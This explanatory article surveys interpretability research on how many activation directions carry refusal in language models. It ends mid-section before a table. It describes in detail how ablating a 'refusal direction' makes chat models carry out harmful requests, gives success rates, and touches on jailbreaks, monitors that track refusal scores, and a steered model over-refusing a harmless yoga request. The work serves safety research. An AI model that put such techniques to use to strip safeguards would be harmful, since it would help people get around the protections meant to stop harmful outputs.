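# How many directions carry safety behaviour in language models

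## What does it mean for a safety behaviour to lie in a few directions?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies train these models further to make chat assistants that answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for a message that bullies a child. Before a refusal appears in the reply, it exists as a pattern in long lists of numbers that the network computes to produce each word. Researchers with access to the network can read those lists, alter them and see whether the reply changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 openly available chat models and found in each a direction that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added. Later work disputes whether refusal depends on only one direction.

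Those lists can vary in thousands of independent ways. A safety behaviour lies in a few directions if a handful of those ways control it. Defining this precisely requires a little knowledge of how the network is built and some school geometry.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The network first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats this matrix as the model's entry point. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. Each part computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old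 one.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can separate it into individual contributions. According to *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), the input to layer l, counting from zero, is the sum of 2l + 1 contributions, one from the embedding matrix and two from each earlier layer. The input to layer 16 is therefore the sum of 33 contributions.

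An activation is the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, or about 6.5 million numbers in total. In large models, the stream has tens of thousands of numbers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that position. Arditi and colleagues therefore measure activations at the few formatting tokens that follow the user's request.

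### Why a concept may correspond to a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length 1, so it specifies only which way to go, not how far. To find how far an activation h extends along a direction r, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives a single number, written r·h. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to adjusting many sliders at once on a mixing desk, with each slider corresponding to a direction.

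The residual stream has no preferred axes, so there is no reason to expect any single one of its 4,096 entries to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though every entry has changed. If a concept has a direction at all, that direction may point anywhere in the space.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts have directions. The best-known example comes from older models of word meaning, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so one fixed vector takes male words to their female counterparts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that support for the hypothesis is uneven. One set of word vectors, GloVe, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in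 an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has its own direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version is false, since language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version survives, but little follows from it, because evidence about one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

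Whether a concept lies along a direction can depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple linear detectors could tell black stones from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time, but they could tell "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. The activations held the information in both cases, but only the second pair of concepts matched directions in them. The same could be true of "refusal" or "harm", and a count of directions depends on how the researcher defined the concept.

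There is still reason to expect models to represent many features as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, which makes directions a natural way to represent features. They also showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, but the features then interfere with one another. If real language models do the same, removing one feature's direction also removes a small part of every other feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to it.

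### Subspace, dimension and rank

A behaviour may need more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding given directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) generate a plane, which has dimension 2. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the list does not increase the dimension, because that vector already lies in the plane. Finding three directions that each affect refusal therefore does not by itself show that refusal occupies three dimensions.

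The rank of a table of numbers is the number of independent directions among its rows. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) builds such a table from 200 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, where each row is the difference between the pair's activations. If a table has only the rows (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0), its rank is 1 because both rows point the same way. Changing the second row to (6, 8, 0.01) raises the rank to 2, though the new direction hardly matters. Real measurements never line up exactly, so "low-rank" is used more loosely in practice, to mean that nearly everything of interest fits in a subspace whose dimension is small compared with the thousands available. Any method of counting therefore needs a rule for which directions are too slight to include.

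Low-rank structure like this also appears outside safety. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study, found that early layers pass information to later layers by writing it into small subspaces that the later layers read. One of these subspaces, in the early OpenAI model GPT-2, has only three dimensions.

### Finding a direction, removing it and adding it

The most common way to find a direction is to take the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. For example, suppose activations had only three entries, and the average was (4, 5, 2) for the harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) for the harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

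The method is crude, but it can give more consistent results than more elaborate ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which applies it to a behaviour other than refusal, computed the direction separately from each half of a small set of items. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Penalised regression on the same items gave a similarity of only 0.29, and its direction separated test items no better.

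Ablation removes a direction. It measures how far the activation extends along r and subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

For r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5, 0, 2), the component of h along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0) from h leaves h′ = (3.2, −2.4, 2), and r·h′ = 0. The third entry doesn't change because r's third entry is 0. If r does not have length 1, we divide the subtracted term by the square of r's length.

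For k directions that each have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another (orthonormal, in the usual term), one subtracts each part in turn:

h′ = h − r₁(r₁·h) − r₂(r₂·h) − … − rₖ(rₖ·h)

With (0, 0, 1) as a second direction, the example becomes (3.2, −2.4, 0). The recipe requires perpendicular directions. If the second direction were (1, 0, 0), which overlaps with r, the recipe would subtract the shared part twice and give (−1.8, −2.4, 2), which still has a component of −3 along r. The correct answer is (0, 0, 2). Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with a projection formula that also works for overlapping directions.

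Steering goes the other way and adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the example, α = 5 moves the harmless average (1, 1, 2) exactly to the harmful average (4, 5, 2). When Arditi and colleagues steered harmless requests this way, one model, Gemma 7B, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for it. The answer is often a matter of degree. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablation made the behaviour rarer, but a few cases remained in both halves of the data.

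Ablation is also an imperfect measurement because it can make the model's replies incoherent. In the example, the average component along r is 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones, but ablation sets it to 0 for every prompt, a value typical of neither. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that the model may therefore be unable to use the altered activation, and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. Since a reply can stop being a refusal just because it is incoherent, Wang and colleagues count an ablation as successful only when the reply is also coherent.

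### What counts as a safety behaviour

In this research, "safety behaviour" mostly means refusing harmful requests. Refusal is convenient to study because it is frequent and easy to detect. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and separately use the model Llama Guard 2 to judge whether the content is unsafe.

The direction's meaning is less clear. The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts captures whatever distinguishes the two sets. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on the direction, and Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction itself might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple description.

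Refusal also comes in more than one kind. Wang and colleagues compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals from a model instructed to turn down every request, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. The replies look much alike, but when the researchers ablated directions drawn from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, the instructed refusals mostly persisted. If results do not carry over from one kind of refusal to another, there is little reason to extend them to honesty or to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that steering can reduce sycophancy and increase honesty. This shows that a useful direction exists for those traits in the settings tested, but not how many directions they depend on. Barez and colleagues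 add that directions drawn from one dataset often work less well on related tasks.

### Why the number matters

The number of directions affects how easily refusal can be monitored. The product r·h gives a score for every token as the model runs. If refusal depends on a single direction, a monitor could in principle track this score and raise an alarm when it drops on a request the model should refuse. With twenty directions, a monitor that tracks only one can miss changes along the other nineteen.

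Arditi and colleagues took the ease of their intervention as a sign that current safety training is brittle, since any model edit or cleverly built prompt that suppresses one direction also removes the behaviour. The inference is reasonable, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only one that does, and may not capture all of how the model represents refusal. Several other directions might also be able to stop the behaviour, and a defender would want to know about those too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that such knowledge can inform both better attacks and better adversarial training, in which developers train a model against attacks.

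The number of directions also matters for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. An encoder turns each image into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text. Much safety training uses written requests. If a harmful image moves the activations along the same few directions as a harmful sentence, training on text could protect against both. If the image moves them along other directions, the model might refuse a written request but comply with the same request in an image.

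## How is the number of directions estimated?

Researchers count directions in several ways, and the method they choose partly determines whether they find that a harmful image and a harmful sentence move a model along the same few directions. Some measure how widely activations spread, some look for directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and some change the activations and check whether the model still refuses. These methods measure different quantities, so a study that finds one direction and a study that finds fifty can both be right about the same model.

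### Spectral counts

Spectral estimators start from a table of activation differences with one row per harmful prompt. Wang and colleagues build such a table from pairs of prompts, while Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the direction along which the rows extend furthest overall, the perpendicular direction along which they extend next furthest, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, σ, whose square is the sum of the rows' squared components along it.

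Suppose the singular values are 10, 3, 1 and 1. Their squares are 100, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 111. The first direction accounts for 90% of that total and the first two for 98%. Four common rules turn these numbers into a count:

| Count | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of singular values above zero | 4 |
| 95% of variance | Fewest directions whose σ² add up to 95% of the total | 2 |
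| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² = 111 / 100 | 1.11 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ = 12,321 / 10,083 | 1.22 |

The 95% rule is easy to understand, but the threshold is arbitrary. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses 80%, and *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports counts at both 95% and 99%. In the example, thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99% give 1, 2 and 3 directions.

Stable rank and participation ratio need no threshold. Both equal 1 when all the rows lie along one line, and both equal the full number of dimensions when the rows spread equally in every direction. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the participation ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. But both measures can be low even when there are many small directions. A table with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.33 has a stable rank of 1.11, though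 its exact rank is 101. Labunets measured stable ranks of about 1 to 3 for refusal in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using 60 prompts from each of seven datasets. A few directions therefore hold most of the squared length, but the others could still affect refusal.

Centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row, also changes the count. For example, the four rows (5, 1, 0), (5, −1, 0), (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1) have squared singular values of 100, 2 and 2, so their stable rank is 1.04. After centring, the rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and the stable rank is 2. The average row, (5, 0, 0), is the difference in means, so centring removes the direction that researchers most often ablate. Centring can be the right choice for other purposes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied models' writing is,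 centres its data because the mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

Centring may remove information that matters for refusal. Labunets computes stable rank without centring. Wang and colleagues tried both SVD without centring and principal component analysis (PCA), which centres the data first. On Llama 3.1 8B, only the SVD directions controlled refusal effectively, perhaps because centring had removed that information from the PCA directions.

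These counts don't measure the model's behaviour. A direction may have a large singular value only because the harmful prompts differ in topic or length, and a direction with a small singular value may still control refusal.

### Directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts

Discriminative estimators rank directions by how well they separate the two sets of prompts. The classic score, Fisher's criterion, takes the squared distance between the two means along a direction u and divides it by the variance within the sets along u:

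J(u) = (u·Δ)² / (uᵀΣu)

Here Δ is the difference in means, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how activations vary within each set. The best directions solve a generalised eigenvalue problem, in which λ is the direction's score:

Δ(Δ·u) = λΣu

*FisherDistill* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that this problem has only one useful solution when there are two classes. Δ·u is a single number, so the left side always points along Δ. If λ is not zero, Σu must also point along Δ, so u must point along Σ⁻¹Δ. The other solutions are the directions perpendicular to Δ, which all score 0. For example, suppose Δ = (3, 4, 0) and the variance within the sets is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the others. The useful solution is then (1/3, 4, 0), which leans further from the noisy first axis than Δ does.

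Discriminant analysis can find at most C − 1 directions for C classes, according to *Discriminant analysis based on projection onto generalized difference subspace* (2019). Splitting the harmful prompts into ten categories and keeping the harmless ones as an eleventh class would therefore raise the limit to ten directions without any change in the model.

Any further directions in a two-class comparison must reflect something other than the means, such as a difference in spread. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that once the classes have equal means, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, the usual kind of training objective. The method therefore removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Some signal can still survive. Suppose that along one direction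 every harmless prompt has a score of 0, two-thirds of the harmful prompts score −1 and the other third score 2. Both means are 0, but a harmful prompt scores lower than a harmless one two times out of three.

Repeated erasure usually gives much larger counts. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this method as iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, an early language model from Google. They removed 36 directions for whether a word starts a phrase and 22 for whether it ends one, though both are yes-or-no properties.

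Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the count can exceed 1 even when a concept needs only one direction. Let S and N be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and call a prompt harmful when S is positive. Suppose the activation has two entries, (S + N, N). The best classifier uses the weights (1, −1), because (S + N) − N = S. Ablating that direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This component still predicts the label, but a linear predictor now explains about 13% of the label's variance, down from 64%. The procedure therefore removes a second direction, and the count is 2.

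One direction would have been enough, because the difference in means points along (1, 0), and ablating it leaves (0, N), which contains no information about the label. Repeated erasure would also have stopped at 1 if the activation had been (S, N), which contains the same information as (S + N, N). In an example with eight dimensions and a concept that needs two, Jin and colleagues counted two directions in undistorted coordinates and eight in each of 200 distorted versions. Weak mixing can go undetected in real data because the signal left after the first round is too faint for the stopping rule. Still, a count from repeated erasure depends on the coordinates as well as the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that ablating the difference in means achieved the same level of erasure in one step, with less distortion.

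Generalised eigenvalue decomposition can also return a long list of directions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used it to rank directions by how well they separate harmful from safe inputs, and ablated up to 500. If the decomposition used only the mean harmful and harmless activations, every direction after the first would score 0 and their order would be arbitrary. Later directions are informative only if the decomposition also compares spread, for example by dividing the variance of harmful activations along a direction by the variance of harmless ones. Li and colleagues do not specify the matrices they compared. Differences in spread could arise because the model represents several kinds of harm separately, or because the harmful prompts cover more topics than the harmless ones.

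Generalised eigenvectors are also harder to ablate, because the simple ablation formula works only for orthonormal directions and these eigenvectors generally don't have length 1 or meet at right angles. *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis* (2022) notes that they are usually scaled so that vᵀΣv, rather than the length of v, equals 1. If the variance along an axis is 4, the eigenvector along it has length ½. For h = (8, 0) and v = (½, 0), the formula h − v(v·h) gives (6, 0), which removes only a quarter of the component. If the variance is ¼, v has length 2 and the formula gives (−24, 0), which overshoots badly.

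The solution is to orthonormalise the directions before ablating them. One keeps the first direction, subtracts from each later direction its components along the earlier ones, and rescales each result to length 1. This changes the individual directions but not the subspace they generate. The formula that Wang and colleagues use has the same effect:

h′ = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺Vh

The rows of V are the directions, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also exists when some directions are redundant. Li and colleagues give the simple formula without mentioning orthonormalising. If they skipped this step, some of the effect they measured at high k could come from subtracting too much rather than from additional safety directions.

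*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) avoids this problem and still gets several directions from two classes. The method trains a nonlinear predictor to tell harmful activations from harmless ones, then finds the directions along which the predictor's output changes fastest. These vary from point to point because the predictor is nonlinear, whereas a linear predictor would give the same direction everywhere. The directions are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, so they can be perpendicular from the start. Their eigenvalues could suggest how many to count, but Winninger found no clear relationship between the eigenvalues and how well the directions steered the model.

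### Ablation curves and steering dimensionality

A direction that separates two sets of prompts does not necessarily affect the reply. When Elazar and colleagues ablated the 36 directions for phrase starts, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The activations contained the information, but the result gave no sign that the model used it at that point.

Causal counts measure behaviour instead. Researchers ablate the top k directions for increasing values of k, plot how often the model still refuses, and look for where the curve flattens. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before any ablation, 20% after one direction is ablated, 8% after two, and 7% after three or five. Most people would count two directions, but someone who considers a 12-point change small would count one. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) suggests looking for plateaus in a similar plot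 when choosing how many directions to erase, and adds that no number is best for every purpose. Gaps between the tested values of k add uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested 1, 2, 5 and 10 directions, then larger numbers, so a curve that appears to flatten at 5 may have flattened at 3 or 4.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a formal version of this count. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest dimension of a subspace that can reliably control a behaviour, which means both inducing and suppressing it. They measure control with two scores:

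- S_add(k) is the share of replies that show the behaviour and are coherent after steering with k directions, on prompts that would not normally trigger the behaviour.
- S_abl(k) is the share of replies that do not show the behaviour and are coherent after ablating k directions, on prompts that would normally trigger it.

The steering dimensionality is t if both scores satisfy two conditions, which Wang and colleagues call monotonicity and saturation. Monotonicity means that adding a direction never lowers the score up to t, so S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for 1 ≤ k < t. Saturation means that directions beyond t change the score little, so S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t. Wang and colleagues set no numerical tolerance for "≈", so deciding whether a score has saturated takes some judgment.

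The coherence test can lower the score considerably. Suppose ablation stops the refusal in 130 of 150 replies, but 40 of those 130 are gibberish. S_abl is then 90/150, or 60%, while a score that ignored coherence would be 87%. Wang and colleagues use another language model as the judge and instruct it to fail a reply only for severe problems, such as a phrase repeated at least four times or long stretches of nonsense.

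The number of directions is defined as the dimension of the smallest subspace that controls the behaviour, but an experiment can test only subspaces that someone has constructed. Wang and colleagues construct subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions using PCA, SVD and K-means clustering. If one of these subspaces controls the behaviour, the true number is at most its dimension. If they all fail, a better-chosen subspace of the same size might still succeed. Their finding that one direction controls safety refusals is therefore stronger evidence than their finding that five directions do not control refusals the model is instructed to make.

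### Directions that work alone and directions that must go together

Wollschläger and colleagues search for directions by gradient descent instead of deriving them from average activations. They start from a random direction and repeatedly make small changes that improve a score. The score rises if ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The score falls if ablating the direction changes the model's replies to harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues also use this approach to find concept cones, which are sets of directions in which every non-negative mixture works too, and report cones of up to five dimensions.

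A model can have a five-dimensional refusal cone even if ablating one direction is enough to stop refusal. Suppose a model has five perpendicular directions. Every harmful prompt has a component of 1 along each, every harmless prompt has a component of 0, and the model refuses when the five components add up to more than 4.5. Ablating any one direction lowers a harmful prompt's sum to 4, so the model complies. Adding 5 units along any one direction makes it refuse a harmless prompt. Non-negative mixtures of the five directions have the same effects, so a gradient search could find a five-dimensional cone. The ablation curve would still be flat from k = 1, because ablating one direction already stops refusal.

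A different rule for refusing gives the opposite result. Suppose there are five kinds of harmful prompt, each with a component of 1 along its own direction and 0 along the other four, and the model refuses whenever any component exceeds 0.1. Ablating one of the five directions stops refusals of only one kind of prompt, so stopping every refusal requires ablating all five. A search for single directions whose ablation stops every refusal would therefore find none.

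If ablating one direction is enough on its own, only one needs to be ablated, however many alternatives exist. A gradient search therefore measures redundancy. Only ablating several directions at once can show whether they add to one another's effect, and Wollschläger and colleagues test this in a separate experiment.

Redundancy also appears in models' weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for choosing the 1% of a model's weights most relevant to refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3–6%, yet either was enough to install refusal.

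### What changes the count

The choice of prompts affects every estimator. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarities between them were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular, so a dataset that mixes categories is likely to spread over more directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more directions to reach 80% of the variance than refusals of harmful ones. Labunets assembled nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, whose recorded refusals began with between 1 and 16 different first tokens per set. The stable rank in the middle and late layers of the same model rose with the number of different first tokens.

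The token position a researcher measures can determine which concept they are counting. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A researcher who measures only one position could therefore miss one of the two directions.

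The effect of an ablation depends on which layer the direction comes from and on which layers it is removed from. In OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, Labunets found that ablating directions from layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues ablate at every layer, Wang and colleagues across the middle third of the model, and Li and colleagues at the single layer that works best. After ablation at one layer, later layers can write the same component back into the residual stream, so removing five directions at one layer may do less than removing one direction at every layer.

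Winninger's counts are even harder to compare with the others because that study edits the model's weights and removes each direction after the first only partially, in proportion to its eigenvalue. "Five directions" there means one full removal and four partial ones.

The count also depends on how researchers score replies. Keyword scoring, which searches for stock phrases, can give very different results from a judge model that reads the whole reply. When Li and colleagues ablated a small set of neurons in Gemma 4 31B, the refusal rate fell by 23.5 percentage points under keyword scoring but by only 2 points when GPT-4o judged the replies. The ablation had mostly changed how the model phrased its refusals. Li and colleagues still use keyword scoring for their ablation curves because it gives consistent results across many runs.

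The score a reply gets can depend on which model judges it and on that model's instructions. Winninger used a lenient judge, Mistral NeMo, and a stricter one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and considers measurement the study's main weakness. It is also unclear how to grade a reply that agrees to help with something harmful but gives instructions that would not work.

### Controls for the ablation curve

Ablating enough directions will damage any model, whichever directions they are. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each ablation with the removal of an equal number of random directions from BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Removing 738 directions that encode grammatical relations between words cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, cutting it to 12%. The comparison was more informative with fewer directions.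 Removing 264 directions for parts of speech reduced accuracy to 62%, while removing 264 random ones reduced it only to 90%.

An ablation curve therefore needs a second curve for random directions at the same values of k, and only the gap between the two is evidence about the chosen directions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results vary widely between random draws, so one draw is not enough. Results also vary between models. Winninger reports that ablating up to 10 random directions left refusal unchanged in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, but in the 1.7B version random ablation raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%.

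Random directions are a weak control when k is small. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, five random directions account for an average of 5/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.12%. The directions a researcher selects usually account for far more, so removing them might have a larger effect simply because it changes the activation more. Jin and colleagues use stricter controls in their study of vision models, including random subspaces that match the variance of the selected ones, the directions with the most variance overall, and directions from classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

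Researchers plotting a curve also need to check for general damage to the model, because keyword scoring would count a broken model's nonsense as compliance. A common check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. When Li and colleagues ablated 500 directions for harmful text, refusals fell by 27 percentage points but perplexity rose by 1,083%, so they attributed the drop in refusals to a disabled model. Winninger argues that such measures are not enough for models that reason at length before answering, and instead let the edited models reason in full on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Qwen 3 8B kept its score after Winninger removed several directions, but the 14B version's score fell, and Winninger could not explain why.

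## Is one direction enough for refusing harmful text requests?

In most chat models tested, ablating one well-chosen direction stops the majority of refusals of harmful written requests. It is less clear whether ablating more directions adds much. In July 2026, Winninger reported that ablating one direction in Qwen3 8B left most refusals in place, and that stopping more than half required ablating at least three. In October, Wang and colleagues reported that in two other models, one of them the same size, ablating one direction was nearly as effective as ablating five. The studies used different models, criteria for success and methods of choosing directions, and the choice of direction probably matters most.

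### The original result

Arditi and colleagues studied five families of open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and formatting token after the request. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and at least five such tokens, so it had at least 400 candidates. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and chose as the "single direction" the one whose ablation reduced refusal most, among those that induced refusal when added and barely changed replies to harmless prompts when ablated.

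The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the chosen direction sharply cut these refusals, and adding it increased refusals of harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues also ran a tougher test on some of the models, using 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and a judge model that checks whether each reply fulfils the request. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model carried out.

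| Model | Unaltered | One direction ablated | Ablated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

Ablation had a much smaller effect on Llama 2 when its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, was in place. That prompt contains explicit safety rules, which might be a second cause of refusal, but Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's content alone did not explain the gap.

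Other researchers have obtained similar results. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), ablating one direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 85% to 4% in Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger, proprietary or future models. They ablated only one direction in each model, so we can't tell from their results whether ablating a second would have stopped the remaining refusals.

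### What a second direction adds

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using subspaces of one, two, three and five directions found by PCA, SVD and K-means. K-means sorts the activation differences into k groups and takes the average of each group, so with k = 1 it gives the ordinary difference in means.

They tested steering on 50 harmless requests. For ablation they used four sets of 50 prompts:

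- harmful requests on their own
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

The model answered each prompt three times. For steering, the researchers tuned the layer and the strength on separate prompts.

One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests in both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with one direction scored nearly as well as steering with the best larger subspace, and ablating one direction suppressed refusals even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. All three methods found a working direction in Qwen, and all but PCA did in Llama. Ablating three or five directions in Qwen lowered the score because the replies became less coherent.

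The results rule out a large contribution from further directions in these two models, but with 50 prompts per setting, the experiment could miss a small one. If ablation succeeds on 45 of 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Testing every subspace on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive than this interval suggests, and the three replies per prompt help a little, but a second direction that stopped another 5% of refusals could easily go unnoticed.

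### Why five directions failed on instructed refusals

When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, Wang and colleagues could not reliably control refusal even with five directions. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry than refusal of harmful requests. They may be right, but their experiment changed more than the kind of refusal, so something else could explain the difference.

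The direction for harmful requests comes from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The direction for refusal in general comes from activations at the end of finished replies, using pairs of replies to the same harmless question, one refusing and one complying. A direction from the end of a prompt can capture what makes the model refuse, but one from the end of a reply may capture only that the text just written was a refusal, not what caused the refusal.

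| Source of the directions | Effect of ablation on refusals of harmful requests | Effect of ablation on instructed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| End of harmful and harmless prompts | One direction suppresses them | Little suppression |
| End of refusing and complying replies | Llama: ineffective. Qwen: refusals change, but coherence suffers | Llama: ineffective. Qwen: refusals change, but coherence suffers |

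The Llama results suggest that it matters where the directions are measured. Directions measured from finished replies failed in all four settings, including plain harmful requests. But one direction measured at the end of the prompt is enough to suppress refusals of those same requests, so these refusals don't depend on more than five directions, and the method must have missed the one that works. It may have missed one for instructed refusals too, so its failure there is weak evidence about how many directions those refusals need.

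The other half of the comparison is more convincing. In both tests, the directions came from the end of the prompt, yet they worked well on refusals of harmful requests and poorly on instructed refusals. The direction that controls refusal of harmful requests therefore doesn't control all refusals. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests did not protect the model from ablation. To follow that instruction, unlike an instruction to refuse everything, the model still has to recognise harm, and the ablation may interfere with this.

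None of this shows how many directions carry instructed refusals. To find out, researchers could take harmless requests with and without the instruction to refuse everything, measure the activations at the end of each prompt, and ablate the difference. One direction might be enough for these refusals too.

Steering and ablation can also give different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with K-means directions from finished replies stopped improving at about three directions, while ablating the same directions had almost no effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering with directions from different categories of refusal produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, but ablation showed that several components of refusal remained.

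### The case for more directions in Qwen3

Winninger tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before answering, and one older model, Qwen2.5 7B, that answers directly. Winninger found directions with recursive feature machines, the method based on a nonlinear predictor, and compared them with those from the difference in means. An ablation counted as successful only if the model agreed to a harmful request and its reply contained harmful information. The table shows success rates in per cent.

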